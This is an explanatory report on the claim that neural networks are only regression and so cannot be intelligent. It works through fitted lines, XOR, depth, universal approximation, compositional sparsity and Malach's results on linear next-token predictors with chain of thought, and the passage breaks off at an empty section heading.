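# Whether regression and interpolation can produce intelligent behaviour: simple parts, feed-forward prediction and emergence

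## The claim that neural networks are only regression

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and outputs a number based on the sum. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs come close to a set of examples. Image classifiers and large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind. Regression is an older, related group of statistical methods that estimate one quantity from others, such as height from shoe size, by choosing the formula that best fits past data.

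Neural networks and regression have a good deal in common. Critics have long argued from this resemblance that a neural network is "just" regression, or just some other simple operation, and therefore cannot be intelligent. This report calls that the deflationary claim.

### Versions of the claim

The bluntest version of the claim reduces a network to multiplication. In *What Neural Nets Really Are*, William Briggs builds what he calls the world's simplest network, which multiplies an input of 7 by a weight of 2 to output 14. Larger networks have more inputs, layers and outputs, he writes, but "none differs in any essential sense from our simple network". He compares them to an abacus, and adds that having more levers doesn't make a pipe organ more alive than a flute.

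Judea Pearl, who won computer science's Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, prefers the phrase "curve fitting". In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) was stuck at the level of associations. A system may learn that fever and malaria occur together but have no way to represent that malaria causes fever, so it cannot work out the effect of an intervention. Pearl's version is milder than the slogan suggests, since he called the curve fitting "complex and nontrivial" and said he was very impressed by how many problems it had solved.

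The economist Brad DeLong, in *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (2025), describes what a language model does as interpolation, or estimating values between known examples. He treats the model as a function from strings of words to the words that follow. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025), he estimates that the chance that anyone has previously written a given twenty-word string is below 0.1%, excluding quotations and clichés. The model must therefore continue strings it has not seen, and on DeLong's account it does so by finding texts close to the prompt and averaging their continuations. This is a loose sense of "interpolation", since it leaves open what counts as "close" or "between". He thinks the result is better seen as a summary of what people typically say in similar situations than as any form of thinking.

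The most common version of the claim in newspapers is that language models only predict the next word. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and not by thinking. Kelsey Piper criticises this sentence in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument.

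Each version of the claim describes neural networks as regression and concludes that they are not intelligent, but many people accept the description without the conclusion. Cheng, Matloff and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets*, argue that networks are essentially polynomial regression, with the degree of the polynomial growing at each layer. They advise trying polynomials first, but draw no conclusion about intelligence. *The New Associationism* (2026) grants that deep learning is statistical modelling and calls it "very powerful". The writer James Somers, whom Mind Matters (2025) quotes to disagree with, even describes the human neocortex as distilling experience into "lines of best fit". In contrast, *Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025), a mathematical preprint, concludes that networks "do not contain intelligence or cognitive ability", only approximations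 learned from data.

The deflationary claim needs the premises that a network only performs a simple operation, such as regression, and that nothing which only performs that operation can be intelligent. Critics usually argue for the first premise and assume the second, though Briggs tries to argue for the second with the example of an abacus.

### From a fitted line to a network

To illustrate regression, suppose a bicycle courier charges 1 euro for 1 km, 2 euros for 2 km and 6 euros for 3 km, and someone who knows only these three prices wants to estimate the prices for other distances.

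The simplest tool is a weighted sum: multiply each input by a weight, add the products, then add a constant. Here there is one input, distance, so the formula is

price = weight × distance + constant.

If the parcel's size also mattered, the model would include it as another input with its own weight. A model of this form is linear, and with one input its graph is a straight line.

No straight line passes through all three prices, so the statistician has to choose one that fits imperfectly. The method of least squares gives the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which here is price = 2.5 × distance − 2. It predicts prices of 0.50, 3.00 and 5.50 euros, which differ from the true prices by 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50 euros, so the squared errors total 1.5.

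A neural network adds steps between the input and the output. *Neural Networks* (2022), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, builds the standard network up from logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a category. A "hidden" layer of units first computes several weighted sums of the inputs. Each sum then goes through a nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line. A popular choice is the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The next layer takes weighted sums of the results, and so on to the output.

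Two hidden units are enough for the courier. Let the first output the distance itself and the second output the distance minus 2, or 0 if that is negative. Then take

price = 1 × first unit + 3 × second unit.

For a 3 km trip, the units output 3 and 1, and the price is 3 + 3 = 6 euros. For 1 km and 2 km, the second unit outputs 0 and the formula gives 1 and 2 euros, so the network fits all three known prices exactly. For a 4 km trip, the network predicts 10 euros and the fitted line predicts 8, and the three known prices are not enough to determine which is right.

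Everything in this network except the rectifier is a weighted sum, which is why neural networks get described as only regression. In *Neural Networks as Linear Regression*, the statisticians Loe, Murray and Wu (2026) introduce networks to their colleagues through one that corresponds to a linear regression. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) describes a deep network as a stack of generalized linear models, a family from the 1970s in which a weighted sum passes through one fixed function. Buckman points out in *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* that the last layer is often a plain linear regression, except that its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Briggs's network of 7 × 2 = 14 has no nonlinearity, and without one any number of layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

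### Training

In the example, a person who could see the courier's tariff picked the weights. Training has to find weights from the prices alone, usually by gradient descent, which works for both the straight line and the network.

For the line, training starts with the weight and constant both at 0. The line then predicts 0 euros for every trip, and the average squared error is 13.7. By calculus, the slope of this error is −15.3 with respect to the weight and −6 with respect to the constant. Both slopes are negative, so raising either number lowers the error. Raising each by a tenth of the size of its slope makes the weight 1.53 and the constant 0.6, and the average squared error drops to about 1.6. Repeated steps bring the line towards the least-squares answer, a weight of 2.5 and a constant of −2, where the average squared error is 0.5 and both slopes are zero.

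In a network, an early weight affects the error only through the units that come after it. Backpropagation therefore uses the chain rule, multiplying how much the error changes with the output by how much the output changes with the hidden unit and how much the hidden unit changes with the weight. For the 1 km trip, the courier network's second unit outputs 0 and would still output 0 if its incoming weights changed slightly, so training doesn't adjust those weights in response to that trip. Training might well find weights that differ from the hand-picked ones but fit the examples about as well.

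The procedure stays the same as the network grows. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says a language model has billions or trillions of adjustable values. It stresses that programmers specify how the model learns from data and leave the rest to training, so nobody has to enter facts such as that apples grow on trees.

### From numbers to text

A language model applies this machinery to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program converts each token into a list of numbers and feeds these to the network, which returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. (The layers of a language model are more elaborate than the courier's.) A forward pass is a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers. The computation within it is feed-forward, meaning that information goes through the layers once without looping back.

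Suppose a language model receives the input "A 3 km trip costs" and its vocabulary holds only "6", "2" and "the", to which it gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The standard way to convert these scores into probabilities is to raise *e* to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If the training text continues with "6", the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.67, about 0.4. If the model had given "6" a probability of 99%, the error would have been 0.01. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to make "6" more likely after this input. Next-token prediction, as this task is called, uses the same measure of error that statisticians already used for logistic regression.

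To produce a longer text, the program selects one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, a process called autoregressive generation. Each forward pass is free of loops, but the whole process is a loop because every output becomes part of the next input. Chatbots can carry information across conversations similarly. The critic who writes as aphyr explains that the operator has the chatbot summarise a conversation and then adds the summary to the input of later runs.

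The loop also lets the model write down intermediate results and use them. A model asked for the total price of a 3 km trip and a 4 km trip under the network's tariff can first write that the trips cost 6 and 10 euros, then give 16. The earlier numbers are part of its input when it produces the last one. Such intermediate tokens are called a chain of thought. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training.

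Next-token prediction on internet text is only the first stage in making a 2026 chatbot. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had only this training, and it continued the sentence with invented history about somebody's election to Congress. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of the scoring concerns accuracy and manners, and some targets reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, whom DeLong quotes, credited reasoning-focused training of this kind for the progress of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. Piper concludes that it is false to call such systems "next-token predictors". A commenter under her column replied that later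 training only shifts the distribution of predictions. They hardly disagree about the mechanism, since a finished model still assigns probabilities to the next token, one forward pass at a time. But those probabilities no longer estimate how a typical document would continue, and the phrase "next-token predictor" leaves out whatever the later scoring has rewarded.

### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

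"Intelligent" is the vaguer term in the deflationary claim. A usable substitute is "complex adaptive behaviour", meaning behaviour that varies with circumstances so as to keep achieving a result, including in new circumstances. For example, a courier shows it by delivering a parcel by another route after finding a bridge closed. An observer can test for this behaviour without settling what, if anything, goes on in the courier's mind.

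Some critics mean roughly this. The AI researcher François Chollet, in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, called language models "a big curve fit" that works by memorization and interpolation, useful for known tasks but inadequate for tasks that demand adaptation to novelty. That is a prediction about behaviour that an experiment could contradict. Harper's complaint that the models do not understand anything at all is less clear, because people use "understand" in different senses. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for whom the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", which is close to adaptive behaviour. She also ties human understanding to concepts, mental models that let people infer causes and predict the results of actions. Others reserve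 the word for something that behaviour could never establish. Consciousness, the presence of any experience at all, is a separate matter, and complex adaptive behaviour implies nothing about it.

### Possible, actual, explained

People who argue over whether neural networks are only regression are often answering different questions. One is whether any network of this type, whatever its size and weights, could show complex adaptive behaviour. Mathematics can settle parts of this question because a theorem can cover every possible network of a given design. Briggs is answering this question when he writes that there is "no hope of creating intelligence from artificial neural networks".

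Experiments can test whether present systems behave adaptively, but the results go out of date. Chollet was describing the language models of early 2024. Pearl was judging the systems of 2018, but he also made a claim about what is possible in principle, calling it a mathematical fact that associations alone cannot answer questions about interventions. Even if regression can produce adaptive behaviour in principle, a trained network may not achieve it in practice. kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, points out that a particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and that nobody knows whether training searches the whole range of algorithms a network could implement.

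People who agree on every fact about a system's behaviour can still disagree about whether a low-level description explains what it does. In a preprint that kripken discusses, Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel hold that scientists do understand neural networks, because people designed the units and know what function they want the network to approximate. They ask why thousands of units should be a mystery if one is not. Kripken answers with a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system is for, the algorithm it uses, and the physical details of how it runs. Someone playing against a chess program may have its code and still need to find out whether it looks three moves ahead or relies on memorised positions. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that using the word "just" confuses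 levels, and other writers appeal to emergence, the idea that a whole can have properties which are hard to read off its parts. In the courier's network, the low-level description is two hidden units and their weights, and the higher-level one is that the price rises faster beyond 2 km. Kripken and Guest's group could accept both descriptions and still disagree about whether the higher-level one adds to anyone's understanding of the network.

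## Linear models and what nonlinearity adds

Neural networks are not linear, and even a few rectifiers can make a large difference to what they can do. If a network's output were only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the critics would have a strong case, because a linear model that runs once can do very little. A linear model that runs in a loop, with its outputs added to its inputs, can do more.

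### Why stacking linear layers does not help

Suppose one layer doubles a distance and adds 1, and the next layer multiplies the result by 3 and subtracts 4. The output is

3 × (2 × distance + 1) − 4 = 6 × distance − 1,

so a single layer with a weight of 6 and a constant of −1 would do the same job. With many inputs, mathematicians collect the weights of a layer in a matrix, a table with one row for each unit and one column for each input. If x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of two layers, and we leave out the constants, then

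W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x.

The right-hand side is one layer with the matrix W₂W₁. Repeating this step merges any number of layers into one, and the constants merge in the same way. A deep linear network is therefore no more powerful than a single linear layer, as Grosse explains in the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons*.

Engineers sometimes use an extra linear layer to reduce the number of weights. Connecting 1,000 inputs directly to 1,000 outputs takes a million weights, while going through 10 intermediate values takes 20,000. But the smaller version can compute only some of the functions that the larger one can.

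### A problem that no linear rule can solve

Many staircases have a light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. Logicians call this rule XOR, short for "exclusive or". Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down, and let the output be 1 when the light is on.

A linear threshold rule outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. The perceptron, a neural unit from the 1950s, works like this. If some choice of w₁, w₂ and b gave the right answer in all four cases, these inequalities would all hold:

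- both switches down, light off: b ≤ 0
- only the second switch up, light on: w₂ + b > 0
- only the first switch up, light on: w₁ + b > 0
- both switches up, light off: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two inequalities for "light on" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for "light off" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear threshold rule computes XOR.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with proving in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute functions such as XOR. Of the 16 possible rules for two on/off inputs, a threshold unit can compute all except XOR and its opposite, according to *The XOR Problem*, an online textbook chapter. The chapter adds that funding agencies took the proof as evidence that neural networks were a dead end. However, the proof covers only single units, and the agencies were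 funding research on networks.

Fitting a linear regression to the four cases doesn't help either. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, shows that the least-squares solution sets both weights to 0 and the constant to 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 for every setting of the switches. Raising the second switch should increase the output when the first is down and decrease it when the first is up. A linear model has only one weight for the second switch, so it can't do both.

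Two rectifiers solve the problem. Write relu(z) for the output of a rectifier that receives z, and take

output = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| x₁ | x₂ | relu(x₁ + x₂) | relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both settings that turn the light on produce the same hidden values, 1 and 0, so the output layer's weighted sum can separate "on" from "off".

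### Linear in the inputs or linear in the parameters

Linear regression can solve XOR if it is given the product x₁x₂ as a third input, which Grosse and Ba add in their slides *Multilayer Perceptrons*. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ then gives the required outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0.

This formula is linear in its parameters, since the output is a weighted sum of three features, and least squares can still find the weights. It is not linear in the original inputs, because one feature is their product. Statisticians use "linear regression" for any model that is linear in its parameters. With the right features, such a model can fit almost anything, but finding them is the hard part.

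One way to add nonlinearity to a linear model is polynomial regression, which includes every product of up to a chosen number of inputs. But even a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 81 million products of up to three pixel values. A model with such generic features can fit the training examples and still predict new cases poorly. The other traditional approach was to design features by hand, which according to *Deep Feedforward Networks* took decades of human effort for each separate task.

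A neural network learns its features instead. In Grosse's example of a network trained on handwritten digits, many first-layer units come to respond to edges at a particular angle, although nobody programmed the network to detect edges. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe a halfway case, in which the weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. This system is a linear regression on fixed nonlinear features. Once training also adjusts the hidden layer, the model is no longer linear in its parameters. Gradient descent on a linear regression heads for the best fit from any starting point, but on a network the result depends on where training starts.

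One could still call a neural network "regression" in the broad sense of fitting a formula to data. Grosse mentions people who say that neural networks are "really 'just'" regression with adaptive features, and says he has never found this a useful way to look at them. The description is accurate, but it doesn't support the critics' conclusion, because the XOR proof applies to models that are linear in their inputs and not to models that can learn their own features.

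### A different regression in each region

As long as each rectifier in a network stays in the same state, either passing its input on or outputting 0, the whole network is a single weighted sum, by the argument about stacked layers. In the courier's network from the previous section, the price is 1 × distance for trips below 2 km and 4 × distance − 6 for longer trips, so the network is one linear regression below 2 km and another above it.

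*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is linear. A network with N rectifiers has at most 2^N regions, because each region corresponds to a pattern of rectifiers being on or off. With one hidden layer, the limit is often much lower, because each rectifier contributes only one boundary. Ten rectifiers divide the range of a single input into at most 11 regions. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines in a plane, and 10 lines make at most 56 regions.

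The LessWrong post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* tries to explain why linear regression often predicts roughly how networks learn, even though networks aren't linear. Its tentative explanation is that many changes to the weights affect only a small cluster of similar inputs, and the network is approximately linear on that cluster. If so, a network is better compared to a collection of regressions, some covering small clusters and some covering broad groups, than to a single regression. The post calls this a "hot take" and offers no experiment to test it.

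### What depth adds

Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding units to one layer. The standard example is a "tent" function on the numbers from 0 to 1, which doubles x up to 0.5 and returns 2 − 2x after that. Its graph rises to 1 and falls back to 0. This folds the range in half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. A second layer that applies the same function turns 0.6 into 0.8 for both original inputs. Every later layer's computation likewise applies to both halves of the range.

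Applying the function twice gives a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces, and applying it ten times gives one with 512 peaks and 1,024 pieces. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) reports that a network with 10 hidden layers can produce the second graph with three units per layer, but a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) explains that this difference arises because adding two zigzag functions adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other multiplies them.

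The deep network in this example produces all 1,024 pieces by repeating one fold. It has fewer than 120 weights and constants, too few to store 1,024 separate regressions. Repeating the fold keeps the network small, but it also means the pieces can't be set independently of each other. Depth helps when the function has some repeated structure.

Matus Telgarsky proved a more general version of this result. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states it, for every large enough L there is a function that a network with roughly L² layers and L² units can compute, but that no network with at most L layers and 2^L units can approximate well. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed that some functions of many inputs are manageable with two hidden layers but need a number of units exponential in the number of inputs with only one (Mukherjee and Talukdar, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*,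 2026).

These theorems are about specially constructed functions, and there are several reasons to be careful about applying them to ordinary networks:

- Counting regions may exaggerate the benefit of depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units even at a fixed depth. With at least as many inputs as rectifiers, one hidden layer can already reach the maximum of 2^N.
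- Typical networks come nowhere near the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. In its experiments, trained networks also stayed far below the exponential limit.
- The benefit depends on what one counts as a cost. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* measures the size of the weights instead of the number of units, and finds that the cost of the repeated tent then grows exponentially at any depth. The tent needs steep sides. If its peak is below 0.5, the output never reaches the next fold, and further layers only shrink it.

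Some experimental evidence suggests that depth helps in practice. Montúfar and colleagues trained two networks, each with 20 hidden units, to separate two classes of points. The network with two layers of 10 followed the boundary more closely than the one with a single layer. *Deep Feedforward Networks* reports a larger experiment on reading house numbers from photographs, in which accuracy on new images rose steadily as the number of hidden layers increased from 3 to 11. Making the network bigger in other ways didn't have the same effect. These experiments suggest that real tasks have some structure that depth can use, though they don't show that the extra layers help by folding.

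### Universal approximation

People who defend neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which concerns networks with only one hidden layer. George Cybenko's version from 1989 starts with any continuous function σ that approaches 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. Let f be any continuous function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and let ε be any error greater than 0. Then there is a number of units m, and a choice of weights and constants, for which

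F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

differs from f(x) by at most ε for every x in that range. Here w₁·x means a weighted sum of the inputs. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that a continuous σ works if and only if it isn't a polynomial, so the rectifier works too. A polynomial σ fails because adding up polynomials of degree 3, say, never gives anything of higher degree, however many units there are.

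It is easy to see why such a theorem holds when there is only one input. Mukherjee and Talukdar build a staircase out of units that switch from 0 to 1 at evenly spaced points, and each unit adds the change in f since the last step. If a courier's price never rises or falls faster than 4 euros per km, 40 such units can match it to within 10 cents over 1 km.

The theorem refutes one form of the deflationary claim. If the right response to every situation is a continuous function of a fixed list of numbers, each within a limited range, then some network with one hidden layer gives very nearly the right response every time. Calling that network regression doesn't change this. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function over a limited range, so the result isn't special to neural networks. An argument that regression can't produce intelligent behaviour therefore has to rest on something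 other than the range of functions that regression can represent.

However, the theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the network. If the staircase construction divides each input into 10 steps, it needs about 10 units for one input, but about 10^784 for a 28 × 28 image. Some functions need far fewer units. Andrew Barron identified a class for which the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of units, so quadrupling the units halves the error regardless of the number of inputs. In the worst case, though, a network may need a separate unit for every possible input, like an entry in a lookup table. Grosse therefore thinks universality isn't very interesting by itself, since all it implies about training data is that a large enough network can memorise it.

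The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, gradient descent may fail to reach them, or it may settle on a different function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. And the theorem covers only inputs within the chosen range, which for the courier is trips of up to 4 km. The courier's network would give a price of 394 euros for a 100 km trip, because it continues its last straight piece forever, and the theorem can't be used to judge whether that price is reasonable.

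### Compositional sparsity

If a shallow network can need an astronomical number of units, why do networks of practical size work so well on images and text? Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that useful functions are built from simpler functions of only a few variables each, and that deep networks can take advantage of this. They call the property compositional sparsity. (An earlier review, *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019), makes the same argument for functions with a known structure of this kind.)

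A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built by combining smaller functions that each depend on at most some small, fixed number of variables. The number of smaller functions must grow no faster than a power of d. Finding the largest of eight numbers is an example. One can compare the numbers in pairs, then the four winners in pairs, then the last two. This takes seven comparisons, each with only two inputs. A rectifier can do each comparison, since the larger of a and b is b + relu(a − b).

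Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can calculate it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. A circuit of simple logic gates can perform any such calculation, and the number of gates is limited in the same way. A tree of two-input gates can replace any gate with more inputs. For example, 11 two-input gates can check whether 12 conditions are all true. The resulting circuit has no loops, and every gate depends on only two values, so it is a decomposition of the required kind.

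They combine this with an earlier result by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues. To approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs with an error of ε, a shallow network needs on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters in the worst case, while a deep network whose connections match the decomposition needs on the order of d/ε². Ignoring constant factors, with 20 inputs and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs 10^20 parameters and the deep one needs 2,000.

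Compositional sparsity explains how deep networks of practical size can represent useful functions. It explains less well why training succeeds, partly because every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, including a cipher with a fixed secret key. A deep network of manageable size can represent such a cipher, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible training procedure could learn it from examples of messages and their encrypted versions. Danhofer and colleagues make this point themselves, using a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. The theorem assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The functions that networks learn must therefore have some further property that secure ciphers lack.

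One possibility is that the simpler parts of a function give some clue to the harder parts. Researchers have proved that gradient descent can learn certain "staircase" functions, in which complicated combinations of inputs build on simpler ones, if it trains a specialised network layer by layer. Another possibility is that the training data includes the intermediate steps. A function becomes learnable if there are examples for each of its small parts, and text on the internet often includes working as well as answers. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain of thought helps language models by splitting a problem into parts that are each easy to learn, but they only sketch the argument.

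They also discuss rival explanations, for example that real data has many inputs but varies in only a few important ways, and accept that this could be true alongside their own. It is still unknown whether gradient descent can discover a sparse decomposition without help, how many intermediate steps the data would have to include, and which decomposition a network would learn when a function has several.

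## Simple rules run in a loop

A linear model that runs once can't compute XOR. It can do far more if its output feeds back into its input and some step in the loop is nonlinear. In a language model, choosing a token is such a step. In a robot or an animal, the physical world can provide the nonlinearity, because each action changes what the sensors register next.

### Feedback with only weighted sums

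Suppose a rule multiplies its input by a weight, and its output becomes its next input. Starting from 1, a weight of 2 produces 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a weight of 0.5 the values shrink towards 0, and with a weight of −1 they alternate between 1 and −1. A rule of this kind with several inputs and outputs can also produce smooth oscillations, and a large one can combine many oscillations, some growing and some fading. Adding a constant only makes the values drift or settle somewhere other than 0. Even when the graph of such a system looks complicated, it is made up only of growth, decay and oscillation.

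Each pass of a linear rule through the loop acts like another linear layer, and a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The loop therefore cannot compute XOR, however long it runs.

Linear feedback can still keep a system steady. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) tests control methods on a system of three numbers. At each step, every number becomes 1.01 times its old value plus 0.01 times the value of each neighbour. Without control, the system grows by up to 2.4% per step, or about elevenfold in 100 steps. Subtracting a tenth of each number at every step would make any disturbance die away instead. A thermostat steadies a room's temperature in a similar way. But the controlled system is still linear, and the controller has only replaced growth with decay.

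### Feeding tokens back

A threshold inside the loop changes this. Take the staircase light again, which is on when exactly one of the two switches x₁ and x₂ is up. Let the rule first output an intermediate token, z₁, and then the answer:

- z₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and 0 otherwise
- answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2 × z₁ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 2 × z₁ | Answer |
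|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each line is a linear threshold rule, and no such rule can compute XOR from the switches alone. The second line computes XOR because it also takes the first line's result as an input.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, extends this trick to every function a computer can calculate efficiently. He proves that for any such function, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate it.

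Like any language model, the predictor scores every token in its vocabulary, but at step t each score is only a weighted sum of the numbers that stand for the tokens so far:

score of token D = W_D · ψ(x, z₁, …, z₍t−1₎).

Here x is the input, z₁ to z₍t−1₎ are the tokens already produced, ψ converts these into numbers, and W_D holds the weights for token D at this step. The predictor always picks the token with the highest score. After T steps, the last token is the answer and the earlier ones are a chain of thought.

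If the vocabulary contains only 0 and 1, the predictor outputs 1 when the score of 1 is at least as high as the score of 0. The difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so choosing the top-scoring token is the same as checking whether one weighted sum is at least 0, which is what a linear threshold gate does. In the XOR example, the first step could give token 1 a score of x₁ + x₂ and token 0 a fixed score of 1.5.

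We can order a circuit of T such gates so that each gate comes after the gates it depends on. The predictor can then compute the gates one at a time, writing each result as a token that later gates can use as input. The T-th token is the circuit's output.

The last step of the proof extends the result from circuits to Turing machines, which are mathematical models of computers. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. By a standard theorem, a threshold circuit can reproduce any calculation of a Turing machine, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the machine's running time. The chain of thought may therefore be much longer than the original calculation, but not exponentially longer.

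The training texts list the value of every gate in order, so each position in the text is a separate linear classification problem, which simple algorithms can solve efficiently. Each step has to be very reliable, because one wrong token can make all the later ones wrong. An error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per step is enough to keep the chance of any error in a 1,000-token chain below 1%. During training, the predictor is always given the correct earlier tokens, but in use it has only the ones it has produced. Malach shows that this difference does no harm when every step is right, because a correct first token gives the second step the same input it would have had in training, and so on down the chain.

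Danhofer and colleagues derive essentially the same theorem from compositional sparsity. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) makes the correspondence explicit by turning each gate into a token.

### How many tokens a problem needs

Malach defines the length complexity of a class of functions, for a given type of predictor, as the smallest number of tokens the predictor needs to compute every function in the class. His main example is parity, the function that determines whether an odd number of bits are 1. XOR is the parity of two bits.

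For up to seven bits, three tokens are enough. Let s be the sum of the bits, and continue the pattern of the XOR example:

- z₁ = 1 if s is at least 4
- z₂ = 1 if s − 4 × z₁ is at least 2
- answer = 1 if s − 4 × z₁ − 2 × z₂ is at least 1

If five bits are 1, then z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0 and the answer is 1. These three tokens are the sum in binary, and the last digit shows whether the sum is odd. Each extra token roughly doubles the number of bits the predictor can handle, so ten tokens are enough for 1,023 bits. The length complexity of parity for linear predictors grows only as the logarithm of the number of bits.

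Parity is hard to learn from answers alone. In the standard version, only some of the bits count, and the learner has to work out which. Malach cites proofs that the number of training steps for variants of gradient descent grows as 2ⁿ for n bits, which is about a billion for 30 bits. When the training data includes the intermediate tokens, predicting each next token is an easy linear problem.

A more powerful predictor can use fewer tokens, but each step is harder to learn. Suppose a predictor can find the parity of a group of bits in one step. Finding the parity of 16 bits takes 15 tokens if it works in pairs and 5 if it works in fours. To learn the first token, though, training has to identify the right group among 120 possible pairs or 1,820 possible groups of four. Malach proves that with groups of up to k bits, the number of tokens falls in proportion to 1/k, while the difficulty of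 learning a step grows exponentially with k.

### Malach's experiments

Malach also trained a linear model with 162 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple words. The model converted the last 64 tokens into numbers, applied one large linear layer and converted the results back into token scores. The linear model and two small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, each continued 50 story openings, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded the continuations from 1 to 10.

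| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 33 million parameters | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Transformer, 1 million parameters | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Linear model, 162 million parameters | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The linear model, which has 162 million parameters, often wrote grammatical stories, but it also produced sentences like "But he knew it was not a good at his sister." Its score was surprisingly good for weighted sums but poor for its size, since a transformer less than a hundredth as large scored slightly higher.

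In the second experiment, a network with 775 million parameters learned to multiply two four-digit numbers. This network wasn't linear, since it had two layers of rectifiers, but it had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. The training texts showed each step of the school method: both numbers split into digits, all 16 products of single digits with the right number of zeros, and then the total. Malach trained the network on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers and tested it on 1,000 of the remaining pairs. It got 96.9% exactly right.

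Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for arithmetic, also scored 96.9%. GPT-4 scored 5.3% and GPT-3.5 scored 1.2%. These figures date from 2023 and compare a network that can only multiply with chatbots that had no special training for the task, so they are weak evidence of which design is better. They support Malach's point that much of a model's success at arithmetic can come from the worked steps in its training data. On the same worked examples, a transformer with 70 million parameters got 72% of digits correct, compared with 99.5% for the multiplication-only network, though Malach notes that a bigger transformer might have caught up.

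### What the theorem relies on

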